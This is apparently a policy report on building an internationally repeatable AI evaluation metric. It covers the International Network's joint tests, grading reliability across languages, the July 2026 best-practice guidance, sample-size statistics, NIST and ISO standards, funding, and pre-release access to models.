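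Koessler and colleagues warn that precise limits also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. A little dishonesty could lower an estimate substantially. If a developer reduced each of the three guesses in the power-company example by a fifth, all three would still be well within their ranges, but the estimated added harm would fall from $50 million to $26 million. The regulator should therefore choose the experts itself and publish their reasoning.

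### What incident records can contribute

Records of past attacks are most useful for estimating common harms. SaferAI used them for much of its baseline and to check the result. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as those in the model, they would collect about $600 million a year in total. The company Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments in 2024 came to $813 million, so the model's income figures are at least plausible.

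The records omit most failures, because attackers seldom report them and victims may not notice them. To estimate attempts from known successes, Murray and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of attacks succeed, which gave 350 attempts per group per year. The 6.4 percent success rate they later calculated would have given about 550. They used 200 because they gave more weight to how many attacks a team of ten has time to carry out.

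Even with complete records, researchers would need a long time to detect the effect of AI on rare attacks. In the power-company example, about two attacks a year would succeed before the new model and three a year after it. Researchers would need almost 40 years of records from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change at the usual level of statistical significance. If there were 10,000 attempts a year, the rise from 200 successes to 300 would be obvious within a year, but investigators would still have to establish whether AI caused it. Researchers can't answer such questions from the growing totals in the AI Incident Database, because the totals don't include the number of uses or attempts, and better reporting can also raise them.

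The absence of catastrophes is very weak evidence that the risk is low. Three years without one are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an annual probability as high as 63 percent. Showing from experience alone that the risk is below one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

Near misses provide more information. If a criminal uses AI to get into a network but fails to spread through it, the case is evidence about two steps of the risk model. Incident reports would be much more useful for this purpose if they recorded where an attack failed and what the AI contributed.

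Experiments can supply success rates that the records lack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), an experimental study that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND, examines how access to AI affects the cyber operations of people below expert level. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent in the success of whole attacks would take about 3,800 attempts with AI and as many without. For a single step whose success rises from 65 to 75 percent, about 330 attempts with AI and 330 without would be enough, which is a practical reason to divide attacks into steps. But researchers cannot run a realistic experiment with a state intelligence service, or with a model that does not exist yet, so estimates for those cases will still depend on expert judgement.

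## Getting the same result in different countries

If several governments each keep their own secret questions, no single country controls the test, but their institutes will rarely get the same score for the same model. The scores differ partly by chance, because each institute chose different questions, and partly because each one runs and grades the test differently. Ten governments have been working together on how to run and grade the tests since 2024.

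Governments work on this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It was using its present name by February 2026, when *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), described a new focus on the science behind AI tests. UK AISI coordinates the Network in 2026. The new name fits the members' agreements so far, which cover how to measure a model but not how safe it has to be.

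### Three joint tests

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Open and closed models, unnamed, acting as agents |
| Languages | 14, in one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, multilingual questions | Harmful requests, cybersecurity | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cybersecurity |
| Who ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Mainly Singapore and the UK | Mainly Singapore and the UK |

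The first exercise is the clearest test of repeatability, because three institutes ran the same benchmarks on the same model. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024), the first results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ranged from 89.9 percent in Singapore to 96.4 percent in the United States. The teams compared code and logs and traced the gap to the limit on how much text the model could produce while reasoning, and to how the software picked the final answer out of the response. If the limit is too low, a model can run out of space before it states an answer it would have got right. After the corrections, Singapore scored 96.2 percent and the UK 94.8 percent.

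This agreement is weaker evidence than three matching first attempts would have been. Teams have more reason to look for mistakes when their result is far from everyone else's, so a team with two errors that cancel out may not find them. Institutes should therefore publish their first results beside the corrected ones, as the Network did here.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes got different but correct scores for the same model because each chose to write its own instructions. The UK used basic instructions and got 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples to its basic instructions and got 77.5. The American team spent more time writing detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7.

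The second exercise was mainly about grading. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, such as requests for help with fraud, and Singapore ran them in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different computing set-ups. An AI model graded the responses and people checked its grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI grader and the people disagreed on 18.9 percent of the Japanese responses, 15.0 percent of the Telugu and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin.

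Disagreements of this size can change a published score considerably. Japan's institute broke down the grades for one set of 400 Japanese prompts, which gives these acceptance rates:

| | AI grader | Human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 359 of 400 (90%) | 319 of 400 (80%) |
| Model 2 | 389 of 400 (97%) | 370 of 400 (93%) |
| Lead of model 2 | 7.5 points | 12.8 points |

The AI grader missed about half of model 1's unacceptable answers and nearly two-thirds of model 2's. Often a response opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, and the AI grader accepted it because of the warning. The true disagreement between the AI and human graders may be larger, because the humans could see the AI's verdict before giving their own. Japan's institute recommends hiding the AI's verdict from human graders in future.

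Human graders also disagreed. In one case, two responses had similar content, but the French grader thought the detail was enough to act on and the English grader did not. Translation can change the question too. An English prompt asked the model to "forge" someone's handwriting, while the Malay version used a word that means "copy", a much more innocent request. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

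The third exercise tested agents, which use software tools to carry out a task. Some of the public tasks relied on a language model to imitate the tools, so the same action could produce a different reply each time. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe how the team made the test more repeatable by writing fixed replies instead. But grading got harder. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two AI graders disagreed with people in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, and that they were more lenient than people in most languages.

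For the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia agreed on common settings, then varied them one at a time. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the amount of text the agents could use had almost no effect. The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so the test environment, rather than the model, may have caused some failures.

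### Members who contribute but do not run the tests

A country can take part in a joint test and still be unable to repeat it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published records of the three exercises to code what each of the ten members did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but others ran the tasks and scored the results with their own tools. The records show no case of Kenya or Canada running a model.

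Since Canada is a rich country, money alone doesn't explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that either country may have chosen its role, and that some activities may have taken place without being recorded. But the pattern had visible effects on quality. In the third exercise, automatic grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the grader.

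A second institute's agreement is weak evidence for a shared metric if that institute only translated and checked answers that the first one produced. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. A less demanding minimum would be for two institutes in different countries to each run every official test from start to finish.

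### The guidance of July 2026

The members turned these lessons into common advice for outside evaluators, published as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated tests of language models, mostly capability tests, and follows the order of an evaluator's work.

The evaluator first writes down the test's purpose and defines the construct precisely enough to measure. If the construct has several parts, the evaluator should measure each one separately. A chemistry test written in very complicated English, for instance, would measure reading ability as well as knowledge of chemistry.

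The Network advises evaluators choosing a benchmark to read some of its questions instead of trusting its title. It also advises them to check whether the benchmark is too easy to separate the best models and whether models may have trained on it.

The evaluator then fixes the protocol, meaning which questions to use, how to put them to the model and how to score the answers. The records should include the exact version of the model and the company that hosted it. The same model can have different abilities when hosted by different companies, for example because one runs a compressed version to save money. Even with the temperature at zero, a model may answer the same question differently on another day.

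Elicitation, in which the evaluator tunes instructions and settings until the model does as well as it can, takes the most care. Tuning on the questions that count toward the final score would inflate it, and the Network describes this as one of the most common and serious mistakes. It recommends using two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score.

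Finally, the evaluator has to check the grading. They should compare an AI grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample, and may get better results from several graders or scoring guides than from one.

Under the Network's guidance, evaluators compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch a badly hosted model, but results that match get less scrutiny, as with the school maths scores, so institutes could agree for the wrong reason. Evaluators should run the same checks on matching results.

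### Why identical prompts can be unfair

It seems fair to give every model exactly the same instructions. The Network agrees that graders and scoring rules should always be the same, but not necessarily the prompts, because an instruction that suits one model may confuse another. Suppose that two models get these scores:

| | Same basic prompt | Best prompt found for each |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73 | 83 |
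| Model B | 77 | 80 |

With identical prompts, model B appears more capable. But a regulator worried about misuse would be more concerned about model A, since an attacker can also look for a better prompt. The 10-point improvement is realistic, because the American and British results on SQuAD 2.0 differed by almost as much for one model.

Identical prompts are still the right choice for some purposes. If a ministry plans to give its staff a standard set of instructions, it needs to know how each model performs with those instructions. Custom prompts also make a result harder to repeat, because it depends on how skilled and persistent the tester was. A well-funded institute would find better prompts than a poor one and so rate the same model as more dangerous.

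A shared standard could set the amount of effort spent on prompt tuning instead of the prompt's wording. Each institute would get, say, the same number of tuning runs per model and the same limit on computing costs, and would also publish the score with the basic prompt. Two institutes would still find different prompts, but their results should be closer than if one had ten times the other's budget.

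### How far apart two scores can be by chance

Suppose that two institutes test the same model with the same method. Each draws its own 200 questions from the same large pool, and they get scores of 62 and 70 percent. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200) = 0.047, or 4.7 points.

The 8-point gap is 1.7 standard errors, and its 95 percent confidence interval, about −1 to 17 points, includes zero. If the institutes differed only in their choice of questions, they would still see a gap of at least 8 points about one time in eleven, so neither has reason to accuse the other of a mistake.

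With 268 questions each, a gap of 8 points would just count as statistically significant. That is still too few to plan for, because if the true gap were 8 points, the institutes would have only an even chance of observing one that large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, each would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 550 questions.

Detecting a gap of 4 points would take roughly four times as many questions. Asking the same 200 questions ten times would not help much, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck in which questions the institute drew. AI 800-3, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how to estimate accuracy beyond the questions in the test. NIST tried its statistical methods on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and in many cases these methods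 measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

The advice on tuning makes the shortage worse. If an institute has 200 questions and keeps a quarter of them for the final score, it has only 50 left, and a score of 66 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. To keep 550 questions for the final score, it would need between about 1,800 and 2,750 in total. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an institute with a large collection could tune on a much smaller share.

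Comparing institutes is far more efficient when they use the same questions. Suppose both use one set of 200, and the model passes 120 in both countries, fails 56 in both, passes 4 only in the first and passes 20 only in the second. The scores are again 62 and 70 percent, but the standard error of the difference is now 2.4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The two teams also need to examine only the 24 questions on which their results differ, much as the American, British and Singaporean teams examined their logs in 2024.

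Institutes could begin each round with a common public set of questions to check that their methods agree, and then use their private sets for the official score. It would not matter much if the model had seen the public questions in training, because this would help it equally in each country.

### What the guidance leaves out

Even perfect agreement on a score would settle little about risk, because the Network left most of the difficult subjects out of its first document. It does not cover:

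- agents, although much of the advice applies to them too
- adversarial testing of safeguards
- propensities, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task
- expert assessment of professional-level ability
- how to build a new test, or how to interpret the results

The guidance could help two institutes agree that a model answers 70 percent of a set of biology questions correctly, but it would not help them decide whether a model with that score is dangerous, whether its filters would stop an attacker, or whether it would deceive its users. Of the measures proposed for AI, the guidance best fits the capability score that Hobbhahn and colleagues designed for the EU. METR's time horizon depends on agents, and the Systemic Risk Index is largely about whether models refuse harmful requests, so the makers of these two measures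 could not claim to follow an agreed international method on the basis of this guidance alone.

The ten members probably had to leave out interpretation to reach agreement. Their laws differ, and calling a certain score unacceptable would have implied a duty to act on it. Members also have not yet decided whether a test should start from a theory of how harm would occur, or how much freedom evaluators should have in filling in a report template. After the Network met in Seoul in July, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) said that the next round of advice would give particular attention to agents.

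### NIST AI 800-2 and ISO/IEC 42119-8

The Network's guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, which also deals with automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the three parts of NIST AI 800-2, which cover choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The third part makes NIST AI 800-2 broader than the Network's guidance. ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed international standard in a series on testing AI, covers generative systems that respond to text with text.

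| | NIST AI 800-2 | ISO/IEC 42119-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the text | A US government agency, after public comment | National standards bodies, by vote |
| Status | Initial draft of 30 January 2026; comments closed on 31 March | Proposed, not yet a published standard |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

NIST AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft, and the Network cited the draft version in July. Its main advantage over the ISO/IEC proposal is that evaluators can use it today. NIST can also revise it without asking other countries, but that makes it unsuitable as the only basis for an international metric, because a new administration in Washington could rewrite or withdraw it.

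An ISO/IEC standard takes longer to develop because many countries have to agree on it, but it is easier for governments to adopt. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. A country that wrote ISO/IEC 42119-8 into its law could better defend itself against complaints about trade barriers than one that had copied a US draft.

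A draft written in one country can become the basis for an international standard. A NIST consortium has a group that will write "zero drafts" of standards for testing AI and submit them to the standards process led by the private sector, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. If ISO and IEC took up such a draft, other countries could change it before voting on it.

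### China's absence from the Network

China takes part in ISO and IEC but is not a member of the Network. Its standards body can propose changes to ISO/IEC 42119-8 and vote on it, but it had no say in the July 2026 guidance. US policy makes membership unlikely for now. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the aims of US participation.

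A Chinese laboratory could still follow the guidance, since advice about keeping tuning questions separate from scored ones isn't political. But a government is much less likely to give legal force to a text from a group that excludes it. China accepts the systemic-importance score for its banks as a member of the committee that writes the rules. The Network's members should therefore take the parts they agree on to ISO and IEC, even if the vote takes years and weakens some of the wording.

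Agreeing on a method would not give every country access to the models it wants to test. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so any institute in the Network can test those models without permission. The most capable American models are closed, so a Chinese institute would have to test them through the developer's service, if it could get access at all. If both countries approved the method, each could at least explain its results in terms the other accepts.

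*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the Network to the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, which all 193 member states established. The panel has 40 researchers and no laboratory, so it could not run the tests, but it could review the institutes' methods. China would find the panel's judgement easier to accept than that of ten governments.

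### Who would maintain the metric

ISO and IEC normally review a standard every five years, but a benchmark can become too easy within months. The standard should therefore specify the method, and another body should maintain the questions, the graders and the version numbers.

NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation program shows how an official body could do this. Outside experts supply original data sets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment so that the data can't end up in training. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) lists quantum science, genomics and public safety as the first subjects. An international version would need several such bodies to hold the data, as would any set of secret questions.

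The Network is the natural candidate to coordinate the institutes, but rotating that job among them does not provide a permanent staff. Someone has to make routine decisions, such as whether a faulty question counts, which version of the AI grader to use, and whether last year's scores need correcting. A small secretariat funded for several years could make these decisions, and the institutes would vote only on larger changes.

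### Who would pay

Human grading is likely to be one of the larger costs. Testing a model on 550 questions in ten languages, with two people checking a tenth of the answers, would require 1,100 human judgements, plus translation. Poorer members could not sustain this from short grants. Adan and colleagues found that all twelve African evaluation projects they studied relied on time-limited resources. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but public records show no dedicated computing power.

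Developers could pay for the tests, since they need the results to sell their models. But a developer that chose and paid its own tester could pick a lenient one, so fees should go into a common fund and the secretariat should assign the institutes. The fund could also pay for computing time in Kenya and other countries that now contribute tasks and translations but don't run the models.

UK AISI summarises a suggestion from France's evaluation institute for limiting the cost of testing. An evaluator with little money should first ask which decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with a light test and go further only if it finds something. For a metric with a legal threshold, every model would get a short test, and only those near the threshold would get the full 550 questions.

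### Access to unreleased models

A regulator wants to know a model's score before the model's public release, when only the developer can give anyone access to it. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until American authorities had judged them secure. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* cites the Telegraph's report that the administration reversed this in October.

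NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* notes that Britain's institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests such models. Britain also coordinates the Network, which includes the United States. If Britain's institute can lose access for a time, a smaller member has no assurance of getting any. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

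An international metric can't depend on one government's permission. The strongest solution would be for countries with large markets to require developers to give an approved institute access to a model as a condition of selling it there, though a developer could release the model later in those countries or not at all. Until such laws exist, one institute with access could publish a provisional score before release, and a second institute in another country could repeat the test on the released version. If no institute had access, the official entry should read "not tested", because a developer that could supply its own figure instead would have no reason to give an institute access.
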